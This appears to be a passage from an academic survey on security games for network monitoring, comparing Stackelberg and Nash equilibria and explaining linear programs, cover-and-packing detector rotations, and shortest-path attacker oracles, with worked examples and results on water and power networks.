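The two models also assume the players know different things. As *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* points out, an attacker who has seen the defender's mixed strategy can respond to it without knowing her payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium, he attacks host 1 four times as often as host 2 because the defender loses four times as much from host 2, so he has to know her losses, which is often a less realistic assumption.

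### Committing is never worse than a Nash equilibrium

With strong tie-breaking, the defender's Stackelberg payoff is at least as high as her payoff in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose she commits to her Nash strategy. Every attack that the attacker plays with positive probability in that equilibrium is a best response to that strategy. Her Nash payoff is an average over these attacks, so an attacker who breaks ties in her favour picks one that is at least as good for her as the average. Her best commitment gives her at least as much as this one. Lin and colleagues use this argument for route attacks, and it needs no assumption about the payoffs.

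Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a broader result for finite two-player games in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy. The leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as good as her equilibrium payoffs in simultaneous play. These include payoffs from correlated equilibria, where a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

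In a zero-sum game, the two models give equal payoffs. Attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so how he breaks ties does not affect her payoff. Her best commitment maximises her minimum expected utility, and von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that every Nash equilibrium gives her this same amount. For the database server and the print server, her payoff is a loss of 3/4 in both models.

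Lin and colleagues extend this to games in which the defender's utility is always −λ times the attacker's, for some positive constant λ. If randomising raises her payoff above that of the best fixed deployment, the increase is λ times what the attacker loses. Panaousis, Karapistoli and colleagues (2016) obtained a similar result in *Game Theoretic Path Selection to Support Security in Device-to-Device Communications* for phones and other devices that pass messages to one another. The defender chooses routes on which the devices' anti-malware software is likely to catch an infected message. When one side's utility is a scaled version of the other's, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide with her maximin strategies, which maximise her worst-case utility.

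### Does the attacker gain or lose?

The defender's commitment may leave both sides better off than in simultaneous play. Lin and colleagues show that if the attacker can take at most one route, every Nash equilibrium gives him his minimax value, the lowest expected utility to which the defender can hold him. His best response to any strategy the defender commits to gives him at least that much.

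Their proof converts the general-sum game into a zero-sum one by reweighting the attacker's probabilities. In the two-host example, detecting an attack raises the defender's payoff by 1 on host 1 and by 4 on host 2, and lowers the attacker's by 2 and 1 respectively. Multiplying his Nash probabilities, 4/5 and 1/5, by the ratios 1/2 and 4 gives 2/5 and 4/5, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. He would play these probabilities if the defender lost exactly what he gained. The defender watches host 1 with probability *p* = 2/3 in both games, so her Nash strategy depends only on his payoffs. It would stay the same even if she lost 400 instead of 4 from an attack on host 2.

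An attacker who hits several targets at once complicates matters, because reweighting each target separately may not produce a valid probability distribution over groups of routes. Lin and colleagues recover the result under one condition. For every target, the amount that detection adds to the defender's payoff must be the same multiple λ of the amount it takes from the attacker's. The sum

defender's utility + λ × attacker's utility

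then depends only on the attack and not on the monitors. Against any given mixture of attacks, the defender helps herself exactly by hurting the attacker, so a Nash equilibrium again holds him to his minimax value.

The same sum limits how much commitment can change the players' payoffs. Let *C*(*A*) be its value for attack *A*. When play moves from a Nash equilibrium to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's gain plus λ times the attacker's gain equals *C* at the Stackelberg attack minus its average in the Nash equilibrium. Neither gain is negative, so the defender's gain is at most the range of *C* (its largest value minus its smallest), and the attacker's is at most that range divided by λ.

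In the earlier game with two separate routes and payoffs of 3, −1, −1 and 1, detection adds 2 to the defender's payoff and takes 4 from the attacker's, so λ = 1/2. Each attacked target adds −1 + 3/2 = 1/2 to *C*, which therefore ranges from 0 to 1. Commitment can raise the defender's payoff by at most 1 and the attacker's by at most 2. The defender gets 0 and the attacker 2 in both models, so these limits can be loose.

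Without a common ratio, the attacker can lose from the defender's commitment. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* contains an example with three targets, one monitor and an attacker who hits two targets at once:

| | Defender, detected | Defender, undetected | Attacker, detected | Attacker, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| Targets 2 and 3, each | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

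In simultaneous play, the defender never watches target 1, because detecting an attack there reduces her loss by only 1. She divides her time equally between the other two targets. The attacker always attacks target 1 and one of the other two, chosen at random, so she gets −12.5 and he gets 4.

If the defender can commit, she watches target 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Every target is then worth 5/3 to the attacker. If he breaks ties in her favour, he attacks targets 2 and 3, which gives her −5 and him 10/3. Monitoring target 1 helps her mainly by making it less attractive to him, which works only if he knows about the monitoring beforehand.

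### When the same strategy suits both models

A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has been observing her. In the two-host game this doesn't matter, because she sets *p* = 2/3 either way. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves more generally that every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if the attacker hits a single target and the defender's resources satisfy a condition called SSAS ("subsets of schedules are schedules"). Under SSAS, a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of that group.

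To see why, suppose the defender's best commitment gave the attacker more than his minimax value. She could switch to a minimax strategy, then reduce the coverage of the targets he had preferred until they were again slightly more attractive than the rest. He would still choose among the same targets, but each would have more coverage than under her original commitment. She would be better off, so the original commitment could not have been her best. The argument requires SSAS because she must be able to reduce the coverage of some targets without changing the coverage of others.

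Nash equilibria in these games are also interchangeable: combining the defender's strategy from one equilibrium with the attacker's from another also gives an equilibrium, so the defender can't pick the wrong one. Suppose that in the two-host game there is an even chance that the attacker has observed the defender's strategy. If he attacks host 1 when he has observed it and plays his Nash strategy when he hasn't, *p* = 2/3 gives her the average of −1/3 and −4/5, or about −0.57. No other value of *p* gives her more against this attacker.

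The condition can fail when one monitor covers several hosts. Another example from the same work can be recast as a network with two gateways and one monitor. Gateway A carries traffic for hosts 1 and 2, and gateway B carries traffic for hosts 3 and 4. Host 1 is a decoy, so the defender gets 10 if an attack on it is detected and 9 if it is not. An attack on host 2 gives her −2 if detected and −3 if not. The attacker gets 2 from a detected attack on host 1 and 5 from an undetected one. For host 2, those payoffs are 3 and 4, and he gets at most 1 from attacking host 3 or host 4.

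If the defender commits to watching each gateway half of the time, host 1 (the decoy) and host 2 are both worth 3.5 to the attacker. If he breaks the tie in her favour, he attacks the decoy and she gets 9.5. In simultaneous play he never attacks behind gateway B, so she always watches gateway A, he attacks host 2, and she gets −2. If she could monitor host 2 without monitoring the decoy, SSAS would hold and the conflict would disappear. She could tell her staff to ignore alarms from the decoy, but the attacker would have to believe that they would. The air marshals have the same difficulty. They could fly part of a tour as ordinary passengers, but an attacker would be unlikely to believe that they would stay seated during a hijacking.

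*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* also measures how often the two models conflict, using 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When the attacker could hit only one target at a time and each resource covered two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, and the conflicts disappeared as the number of possible schedules grew. Conflicts were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets.

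These results are only a rough guide to networks. In the random games, only the coverage of each target matters, which is not true of attacks along routes. Lin and colleagues' result for single routes concerns the attacker's payoff, and they warn that an optimal Stackelberg strategy doesn't always limit him to his minimax value. A network operator who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching therefore can't generally assume that one strategy suits both cases.

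### Is it wishful to assume favourable ties?

Strong tie-breaking is the usual convention. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) uses it for a defender who keeps changing a system's configuration to frustrate attackers. Taken literally, the assumption is odd, because an attacker has no reason to break ties in the defender's favour and would need to know her losses to do so.

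The usual reply is that the defender can slightly change her probabilities to make the attacker strictly prefer the attack she wants, so she doesn't need him to break ties in her favour. Suppose *x* is her optimal strategy and *A* is the tied attack she prefers. If some strategy *y* makes *A* strictly better for the attacker than every other attack, she can play *y* with a small probability ε and *x* otherwise. He then strictly prefers *A*, and her expected utility changes only in proportion to ε. In the two-host game, *y* can be to always watch host 2. With ε = 0.01, she watches host 1 with probability 0.66. Attacking host 1 then gives the attacker 0.02 more expected utility than attacking host 2, and her own expected utility falls by less than 0.01.

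Equilibrium also requires the attacker to break the tie in the defender's favour. If he sometimes chose host 2 at *p* = 2/3, she would have no best commitment, because she could always improve by moving a little closer to 2/3 from below.

Both arguments fail if no such *y* exists. Suppose host 1 holds two files, each worth 2 to the attacker. The defender loses 1 if he takes the first and 3 if he takes the second. Any monitor on the host protects both files equally, so no change in *p* can make the attacker prefer the first. Under strong tie-breaking, the defender's predicted payoff is still −1/3, but if he always takes the second file, the highest payoff she can approach is −1.

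Such coincidences do not occur in generic games, where the leader's equilibrium payoff is a single number. In the two-file game it can be anything from −1 to −1/3, depending on which file the attacker takes. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, also analyse nongeneric games and again find that the leader's payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those in simultaneous play. An individual payoff can still be lower. In simultaneous play, the defender's payoff in the two-file game ranges from −12/7 to −4/5. Committing first improves both ends of this range, but a leader who gets −1 does worse than in the best Nash equilibrium. Networks can easily produce ties, because machines behind the same sensor may be equally valuable to a thief but differ in value to their owner.

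Deterrence can fail for a similar reason. If a caught attacker gets 0 and staying away also gives him 0, even certain detection only makes him indifferent. Suppose the defender loses 1/2 cleaning up after a detected attack. Under strong tie-breaking, perfect monitoring keeps him away. But no strategy makes staying away strictly better for him, so he may attack anyway and she would lose the 1/2. Lin and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that a detected attacker always gets a negative payoff.

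In practice, the defender may not know the attacker's payoffs precisely. Suppose host 2 is worth 1.1 to him instead of 1. He then switches to it once *p* exceeds about 0.645, and a defender who chose 0.66 loses 2.64 instead of 0.34. She therefore has to set *p* far enough below the tie to allow for errors in her estimates, and perhaps in the attacker's observations, which a later section considers. At *p* = 0.6 she loses 0.40, and he stays with host 1 as long as host 2 is worth less than 4/3 to him. If she has no idea what he values, she can set *p* = 1/5, which limits her expected loss to 4/5 whichever host he attacks.

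## Linear programs and network covers for finding the best mixed strategy

With two hosts and one monitor, the defender can find her best mixed strategy by working out where two lines cross. When there are hundreds of monitor sets and attacks, she needs a linear program, which she can use because her expected utility against each attack is linear in the probabilities she assigns to the monitor sets.

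### The program for a zero-sum game

Jain and colleagues use the standard formulation, which has a variable *x*(*S*) for each monitor set *S* and a variable *u* for the utility that the defender can guarantee.

| Line of the program | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Maximise *u* | Makes the guaranteed utility as high as possible |
| *u* ≤ Σ *x*(*S*) × *U*(*S*, *A*), for every attack *A* | Keeps *u* at or below her expected utility against each attack |
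| Σ *x*(*S*) = 1 | Makes the probabilities add up to 1 |
| *x*(*S*) ≥ 0, for every monitor set *S* | Rules out negative probabilities |

Because *u* cannot exceed the defender's expected utility against any attack, its highest possible value for a given mixed strategy is her expected utility against the worst attack. The defender calculates each *U*(*S*, *A*) beforehand, so these numbers are constants and the program stays linear even if calculating them involves multiplying escape probabilities along a route.

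In the example with a database server worth 3 and a print server worth 1, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the probabilities of watching each. The constraints are *u* ≤ −3*x*₂ for an attack on the database server, *u* ≤ −*x*₁ for an attack on the print server, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1. The solution is again *x*₁ = 3/4, with a guaranteed utility of −3/4.

### The attacker's mixture as a proof

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has a variable *y*(*A*) for each attack, and these variables form a mixed strategy for the attacker:

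minimise *w*, subject to *w* ≥ Σ *y*(*A*) × *U*(*S*, *A*) for every monitor set *S*, with Σ *y*(*A*) = 1 and every *y*(*A*) ≥ 0.

The attacker looks for the mixture of attacks that leaves the defender worst off when she replies with her best monitor set. Any mixture of attacks gives an upper bound on the payoff she can guarantee. If no single monitor set earns her more than *w* against the mixture, no mixed strategy does either, because a mixed strategy only averages over monitor sets. By linear programming duality, the lowest upper bound equals the highest payoff she can guarantee. To prove that a mixed strategy is optimal, it is therefore enough to find a mixture of attacks whose upper bound equals the payoff the strategy guarantees.

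In the two-server example, the attacker under that mixture targets the database server with probability 1/4 and the print server with probability 3/4. The defender's expected loss is then 3/4 wherever she puts her monitor.

The same argument proves that 4/9 is the smallest loss the defender can guarantee in the earlier network with three parallel links, two targets and two monitors. The attacker picks one of the parallel links at random. He then attacks the first target, worth 1, with probability 2/3, or continues over link 4 to the second target, worth 2, with probability 1/3.

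- If the monitors are on two parallel links, he gets through only on the third. The expected loss is 1/3 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2) = 4/9.
- If one monitor is on a parallel link and the other on link 4, he cannot reach the second target, and he reaches the first only by an unwatched link. The expected loss is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9.

This covers all six ways to place two monitors, and using fewer monitors can't reduce the loss. Every mixed strategy therefore loses at least 4/9 against this attacker, and the strategy given earlier never loses more than that. To find the attacker's probabilities, let *q* be the probability that he attacks the first target. The loss is (2 − *q*)/3 for one kind of placement and 2*q*/3 for the other, and these are equal when *q* = 2/3.

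The attacker attacks the print server three times as often as a database server worth three times as much, because the defender watches the valuable components more. Milošević and colleagues found this pattern in their 2019 game whenever no two sensor locations cover the same component. In that case, the attacker chooses among the components worth attacking with probabilities inversely proportional to their values.

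The mixture also helps show where reducing damage would help the defender most. If better backups cut the loss from an undetected attack on the print server from 1 to 0.9, the defender's guaranteed loss falls from 0.75 to about 0.69. The same cut at the database server, from 3 to 2.9, lowers it only to about 0.74.

### One program for each attack in a general-sum game

In a general-sum game, the attacker chooses the attack that is best for him, which may not be the worst one for the defender. Maximising her minimum utility can therefore make her too cautious. Lin and colleagues describe a method that solves a separate linear program for each attack *A*. If *V*(*S*, *A*) is the attacker's utility from *A* against monitor set *S*, the program is:

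maximise Σ *x*(*S*) × *U*(*S*, *A*), subject to Σ *x*(*S*) × *V*(*S*, *A*) ≥ Σ *x*(*S*) × *V*(*S*, *A*′) for every other attack *A*′, with Σ *x*(*S*) = 1 and every *x*(*S*) ≥ 0.

The inequalities confine the program to the best-response region of *A*. The defender solves the program for every attack and keeps the solution that gives her the highest utility. This solution is optimal because the regions together contain all her mixed strategies.

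In the earlier game with two hosts and separate payoffs, where *p* is the probability that the defender watches host 1, the program for host 1 maximises −(1 − *p*) subject to 2(1 − *p*) ≥ *p*. The program for host 2 maximises −4*p* subject to the reverse inequality. Both programs give *p* = 2/3, and the defender keeps the first solution because it gives her the higher payoff.

Some programs may have no solution. If the company had a third host worth only 1/2 to the attacker, no choice of probabilities could make attacking it a best response, because one of the other two hosts is always worth at least 2/3 to him. The defender can discard the program for that third host.

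The inequalities allow ties, so this method finds a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. A defender who doesn't want to rely on favourable tie-breaking can require *A* to beat every other attack by a small margin.

With a list of *N* monitor sets and *M* attacks, the defender solves *M* linear programs, each with *N* variables and roughly *M* constraints. A zero-sum game needs only one program of about this size. Since algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, the running time in both cases grows polynomially with *N* and *M*.

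### When the lists are too long

Even a small network can give the defender and attacker an enormous number of options. Jain and colleagues consider 20 nodes with a link between every pair, or 190 links in total. A defender with five monitors can place them in about 2 billion ways, and an attacker has about 6.6 × 10^18 paths that never visit a node twice, counting every possible start and end. With a single entry point and a single target, the attacker still has about 1.7 × 10^16 paths, and a payoff table for that smaller game would have more than 10^25 entries.

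Leaving out inferior strategies barely shrinks the linear program. For a network with 200 sensor locations, 200 components, ten detectors and up to ten simultaneous attacks, Dahan and colleagues count 2.37 × 10^16 variables and as many constraints. They prove that in large networks both sides always use all their resources, so the program can omit monitor sets with fewer than ten detectors and attacks on fewer than ten components. This removes only about 5 percent of each side's strategies.

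There is probably no fast method that works for every network. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the defender's best mixed strategy from a description of the graph is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The best strategy can be much shorter than the lists. A zero-sum program always has an optimal solution that mixes no more monitor sets than there are attacks. If the attacker can damage one of 200 pipes, the defender needs at most 200 of her 2 × 10^16 monitor sets. She can find them by starting with a small program and adding monitor sets and attacks as needed, as a later section explains. She can also construct a good strategy directly from the network's structure.

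### Covers and packings

Dahan and colleagues developed this structural approach for detectors that each monitor a known set of components. A cover is a set of locations where detectors would together monitor every component. Let *n* be the size of the smallest cover. A defender with *n* detectors could monitor every component all the time, so suppose she has only *b* < *n*.

The defender arranges the *n* locations in a circle, picks one at random, and puts detectors there and at the next *b* − 1 locations. Each location then has a detector with probability *b*/*n*. A detector in at least one of the locations can detect an attack on any given component, so she detects any single attack with probability at least *b*/*n*.

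The attacker can use a packing, which is a set of components chosen so that no detector can monitor more than one of them. Let *m* be the size of the largest packing. If he attacks a component of this packing at random, *b* detectors monitor at most *b* of its *m* components, so the defender detects him with probability at most *b*/*m*. *m* never exceeds *n*, because a cover needs a different location for each component in the packing.

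The defender's rotation and the attacker's random choice are valid but not always optimal solutions to the two linear programs for zero-sum games, so the best detection probability lies between *b*/*n* and *b*/*m*.

Suppose *n* = 12, *m* = 10 and *b* = 3. The defender watches three consecutive locations around the circle (1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on), choosing each of the 12 possible sets with probability 1/12. She detects any attack with probability at least 3/12 = 0.25, and no strategy can guarantee more than 3/10 = 0.30.

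She can use the same bounds to decide how many detectors to buy. To guarantee a detection rate of 0.5, six are enough, because 6/12 = 0.5. Four are too few, because they could guarantee at most 4/10. Five might be enough, although rotating them guarantees only 5/12, or about 0.42, so she would need some other strategy. For a target rate α, she needs at least αm detectors and at most αn, both rounded up.

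If *n* and *m* are equal, rotation is optimal. Dahan and colleagues describe one such case, in which an attacker travels along links to a target while perfect monitors watch the links. The smallest cover is then a minimum cut, the smallest set of links that includes at least one link from every route. The largest packing is the largest set of routes that share no links. The cut and the packing have the same size, by a classical theorem of graph theory.

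In the fully connected network of 20 nodes, with one entry point and one target, both numbers are 19. The defender can rotate her five monitors over the 19 links into the target and detect the attacker with probability 5/19, or about 26 percent. No mixed strategy does better, and finding this one doesn't require listing any paths. This shortcut requires targets of equal value. In the network with three parallel links, a defender who rotated two monitors over those links would lose 2/3 at the more valuable target instead of 4/9.

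When *n* and *m* differ, the defender may do better by using more locations than the smallest cover contains. Suppose three machines form a triangle, the attacker taps one of the three links, and the defender has one monitor, which covers both links of the machine it is placed on. Two machines cover all the links, so choosing between them with equal probability guarantees a detection probability of at least 1/2. If the defender instead chooses among all three machines with equal probability, she detects any attack with probability 2/3.

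### Thirteen water networks

Finding the smallest cover is also NP-hard, but the integer program for it has only one variable per location and one constraint per component. Dahan and colleagues solved it, and the corresponding program for packings, for 13 benchmark water networks. They simulated which leaks a detector at each node would notice, then calculated how many detectors a utility would need to detect 75 percent of attacks. Five of the networks illustrate the range:

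| Network | Pipes | Largest packing (*m*) | Smallest cover (*n*) | Detectors needed, at least | Detectors that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bwsn1 | 168 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| ky13 | 940 | 28 | 30 | 21 | 23 |
| bwsn2 | 14,822 | 352 | 361 | 264 | 271 |
| dover | 16,000 | 119 | 121 | 90 | 91 |
| mnsr | 25,484 | 50 | 52 | 38 | 39 |

In six of the 13 networks, *n* and *m* were equal, so rotation was optimal. In the other seven, its detection rate was at most 1.7 to 6.7 percent below the best possible rate, depending on the network. The solver took less than half a second per program on the smaller networks and about a minute on the largest.

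These results are encouraging for computation, but they also show that randomising saves few detectors. Detecting 75 percent of attacks takes about three quarters of the detectors needed to monitor the whole network permanently. In the largest network, 52 detectors would cover all 25,484 pipes, so a utility that can afford 52 has no need to randomise.

The detection rates also assume that a detector never misses a leak within its range. If every detector has the same probability of detecting one, both bounds are multiplied by that probability. At 80 percent reliability, the 39 detectors in the largest network would guarantee a detection rate of 60 percent instead of 75.

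If a solver can't find the smallest cover in time, the defender can rotate over any cover she has found. The guarantee is then *b* divided by the size of that cover.

### Several attacks at once

The attacker in Dahan and colleagues' model can hit several components at once and wants as many attacks as possible to go undetected. The rotation's guarantee still holds because it applies to each component separately. In the example with 12 locations and three detectors, a defender who faces four simultaneous attacks detects at least 4 × 0.25 = 1 of them on average. If the attacker spreads his four attacks evenly over the packing, she detects at most 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 on average.

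They also prove that the best detection rate doesn't depend on the number of attacks, as long as this number is at most *m*. When it is smaller than *m*, an optimal strategy against a single attack is also optimal against several, so the defender doesn't need to know how many to expect. In the game with 200 components, solving for one attack instead of ten cuts the number of constraints from about 2 × 10^16 to roughly 200. With more than *m* attacks, the attacker has to hit some components that a single detector can see together, and the result may not hold.

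The detection rate is an average, but a defender may care more about catching at least one attack, since one alarm can expose the rest. Suppose each of the 12 locations sees a different component, and the attacker hits the components at locations 1, 4, 7 and 10. Three detectors side by side always catch exactly one attack. If he hits the components at locations 1 to 4, the defender still catches one attack on average, but half of the time she catches none.

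The defender can reduce this risk by choosing any three of the 12 locations at random instead of three neighbouring ones. Each location still has a detector a quarter of the time, but she catches at least one of four attacks with probability 0.75, wherever the attacks are.

### Components of unequal importance

Equal rotation can be a poor strategy if some components are much more valuable than others. Milošević and colleagues showed in 2019 that the defender's expected loss with equal rotation is at most the highest component value times (*n* − *b*)/*n*. Their bound on the strategy's distance from equilibrium grows with the gap between the highest and lowest values. For the database server and the print server, equal rotation is the coin toss, which loses twice as much as the optimal strategy.

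A later method adjusts the probabilities to the components. Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels*, give each component a security level between 0 and 1, which represents the effort that an attack on it requires. A sensor raises the level of every component it sees to 1, and the defender maximises the lowest expected level. This is the earlier zero-sum game in another form, with 1 minus the security level as the component's value. Their method has three steps:

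1. An integer program chooses which locations to use and how often to watch each. It treats every component at a location as if it were as weak as the weakest one there. Components that no chosen location sees must already be secure enough without a sensor.
2. A second algorithm turns these probabilities into a mixed strategy. The number of monitor sets in it is at most one more than the number of locations.
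3. Another integer program finds a packing for the attacker, which gives an upper bound on what any strategy could achieve.

The method is exact if no two locations see the same component. With overlaps, it can do worse than equal rotation, as the small network that illustrates their model shows. It has three locations in a row. Each sees a component with level 0.5 that no other location sees, and the middle location shares a component with level 0.2 with each neighbour. (Two further components have level 0.8 and don't affect the result.)

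Suppose the defender has one sensor. The first step treats every component as having level 0.2, so it calculates a value of only 0.47 for rotation over all three locations. It therefore selects a strategy that leaves a component with level 0.5 unwatched, which guarantees 0.5. But each of the weakest components is visible from two locations, so rotation actually achieves 0.67. No strategy can do better, because an attacker who picks at random among the three components with level 0.5 faces an average level of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67.

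The method did much better in tests on large networks. On ky5, a water network in Kentucky with 420 nodes and 496 pipes, its result was on average 3.6 percent from the optimum. The security levels were assigned at random, so this test may not reflect how critical components cluster in a real network.

They also tested it on a standard model of a power system with 2,383 buses (connection points), 3,037 possible sensor positions and 1,042 loads that an attacker could manipulate. They compared it with column generation, which adds monitor sets to a linear program as needed, and with multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights repeatedly shifts the attacker's probabilities towards poorly protected components and averages the defender's best responses. They gave each method ten minutes.

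| Sensors | Method | Gap to upper bound | Time (seconds) | Locations in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Covers | 0% | 1.6 | 223 |
| 50 | Column generation | 0% | 71.3 | 373 |
| 50 | Multiplicative weights | 0.3% | 227.7 | 430 |
| 300 | Covers | 0% | 39.2 | 344 |
| 300 | Column generation | 24% | 600 | 1,086 |
| 300 | Multiplicative weights | 0.3% | 591 | 612 |

The cover method was optimal for all six numbers of sensors tested, from 50 to 300. It also produced simpler schedules, which matters if inspection crews have to carry the sensors from place to place. On the water network, it never used more than 20 locations, while the other two methods used up to 180.

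*Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) adapts the cover approach to sensors that differ from one another, using a heuristic that first removes the overlaps. The heuristic starts with the location in the cover that sees the most components and assigns it every component within its range. It then moves on to the location with the next-largest range, and continues until each component belongs to exactly one location.

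## The attacker oracle and the search for the least-watched route

The linear programs for the defender's best mixed strategy require a list of attacks, which she can't write out for a large network. But for any one mixed strategy, only the attacker's best response matters, so she can work without the list if she can find that response. An attacker oracle is a procedure that finds it. The oracle takes the defender's mixed strategy, given as the monitor sets in its support and their probabilities, and returns one best attack and the attacker's expected utility from it.

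When the attacks are routes to a single target, the best response is the least-watched route, the one with the highest non-detection probability. If there are several targets and the attacker can choose only one, the oracle finds the least-watched route to each target, calculates what each is worth to the attacker, and returns the most valuable.

### Scoring, correcting and certifying a defence

The earlier network with three parallel links can illustrate the oracle's three uses. Links 1, 2 and 3 each lead to a target worth 1, link 4 leads from that target to another worth 2, and the defender has two perfect monitors.

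The defender can use the oracle to score a proposed defence. RANGER computes coverage by adding marginals. Against the most even mixed strategy with that coverage, the oracle returns a route to the second target that gives the defender an expected loss of 8/15, not the 2/5 that RANGER predicts. Jain and colleagues scored RANGER in this way on road maps of southern Mumbai, with two checkpoints and three targets worth 500 on average. RANGER's strategy was worse than the best one in 90 percent of trials on maps with 45 nodes and in every trial on maps with 129 nodes. It increased the defender's loss by an average of 215 on the smaller maps and 250 on the larger ones, or about half the value of a typical target.

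The oracle can also find a constraint that is missing from the defender's linear program. Suppose she has listed only the three routes to the first target. The program's solution is then to choose evenly among the three pairs of parallel links, with a loss of 1/3. Given this strategy, the oracle returns a route to the second target, which raises the defender's loss to 2/3. She can add that route to the program and solve it again. The double-oracle method in the next section repeats this step many times.

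The defender can use the oracle to confirm that no attack is worse than she expects. For her best mixed strategy in this network, the oracle returns 4/9, which is the most she can expect to lose on any route. To prove that no other strategy does better, she also needs the lower bound from the attacker's mixture in the previous section.

### What happens when an oracle misses the best attack

An exact oracle always returns a best response, while a heuristic oracle is faster but may return a worse attack. In a zero-sum game, returning a worse attack makes the defence look safer than it is. For example, a heuristic that added marginals along each route would make the same error as RANGER.

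The same problem arises in other large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe exploitability as a strategy's performance against its worst-case opponent. Because this opponent is too hard to compute in large games, they train an approximate one using search and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). If the trained opponent beats a strategy, the strategy has a weakness, but a strategy it fails to beat may still have one that training didn't find.

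A heuristic oracle is therefore still useful for finding attacks. The defender can calculate the exact value of any route it proposes by averaging over her monitor sets, and if that value exceeds the claimed maximum loss, the claim is wrong. But she can't use a heuristic oracle to certify her defence, because its failure to find a better attack doesn't prove that none exists.

In a general-sum game, an oracle that misses the attacker's best response can underestimate or overestimate the defender's loss. Take the earlier company with two hosts, where *p* is the probability that the defender watches host 1. At *p* = 0.7 the attacker prefers host 2 and she loses 2.80, but an oracle that missed host 2 would predict a loss of only 0.30. At *p* = 0.6 he prefers host 1 and she loses 0.40, but an oracle that missed host 1 would predict a loss of 2.40.

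### Routes past monitors in known positions

The search is easiest when the attacker knows where every monitor is. In Lin and colleagues' model, a sensor on link *e* detects a passing intruder with probability *p*(*e*), so his chance of escape is the product of 1 − *p*(*e*) over the links of his route. Standard algorithms find the route with the smallest sum instead of the largest product, but logarithms convert one problem into the other. If each link has the weight

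*w*(*e*) = −log(1 − *p*(*e*)),

then the total weight of a route is minus the logarithm of its escape probability. The route with the smallest total weight is therefore the one with the best chance of escape.

Suppose an intruder can take either a single link whose sensor detects 58 percent of intruders, or two links whose sensors each detect 30 percent. With natural logarithms, the single link has weight 0.87, and the other two links have weight 0.36 each, or 0.71 in total. The longer route is better for the intruder because he escapes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.42 on the single link.

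Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can do the search. It works outwards from the starting point and keeps only the best route found so far to each node. It requires non-negative weights, and the weights here meet that condition because no escape probability exceeds 1. A perfect sensor would give its link an infinite weight, so the oracle deletes that link. If there are several entry points, the oracle adds an artificial starting node with a link of weight 0 to each of them. The intruder can't gain by going in circles, because each extra link either lowers his chance of escape or leaves it unchanged.

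One run gives the distance *d* to every target, and the best escape probability for that target is e^(−*d*). An attacker who can hit several targets at once decides about each one separately. With the earlier payoffs of 3 for an undetected attack and −1 for a detected one, his expected utility from a target is 4e^(−*d*) − 1. He therefore attacks every target with an escape probability above 1/4, or a distance below about 1.39.

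The running time is at most proportional to the total number of nodes and links multiplied by the logarithm of the number of nodes, so the method suits large networks. Lin and colleagues compared it with a complete search on 500 small networks, and the method found a best response every time.

Other attacks can be hard to plan even without a hidden draw. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) considers an attacker who can abandon a group of security controls after a failed attempt, attack elsewhere and return later. Computing the attacker's optimal value is NP-hard if he must breach every control in some groups but can choose between alternatives elsewhere.

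### Why a hidden draw defeats the shortest-path search

Against a mixed strategy, the attacker's chance of escape is an average of products, one for each monitor set. The logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms, so the weights above no longer give the right answer. Lin and colleagues show with a small example that no other weights work in general either.

An intruder passes through two stages and chooses branch 0 or branch 1 at each. The defender tosses a fair coin to choose between two monitor sets. Set A puts perfect sensors on branch 1 at both stages, and set B puts them on branch 0 at both stages.

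| Branches taken | Escape under set A | Escape under set B | True average | Estimate from multiplying link averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

No set of link weights can reproduce the true averages. If one did, each link would have an escape factor, and the product of the factors along a route would be its escape probability. The factors for branch 0 at the two stages would multiply to 1/2, and so would the factors for branch 1, so all four would be positive. A route that switched branches would then also have a positive escape probability, but its true escape probability is zero.

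The weights fail because the danger on a link depends on how the intruder reached it. If he gets past the first stage on branch 0, set A must be in place, so at the second stage he is completely safe on branch 0 and certain to be caught on branch 1. An intruder who reaches the same point by branch 1 faces the opposite risks.

Some mixed strategies still allow an easy search. If the defender uses only one sensor at a time, detection probabilities add up along a route, so the oracle can run Dijkstra's algorithm. It weights each link by the probability that the sensor is there times the probability that it works.

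The search is also easy if the defender decides independently for each link whether to watch it. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages, so the oracle can use the logarithmic weights with each link's average detection probability. But a defender who always deploys five monitors can't make independent decisions, because putting a monitor on one link leaves fewer for the others.

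If the monitors are perfect and the mixed strategy contains only a few monitor sets, the oracle can try every combination of sets that the attacker might evade. For each combination, it deletes the links that those sets watch and checks whether a route to the target remains. This takes about a thousand quick checks with ten monitor sets but about a trillion with 40, so the approach works only for small supports.

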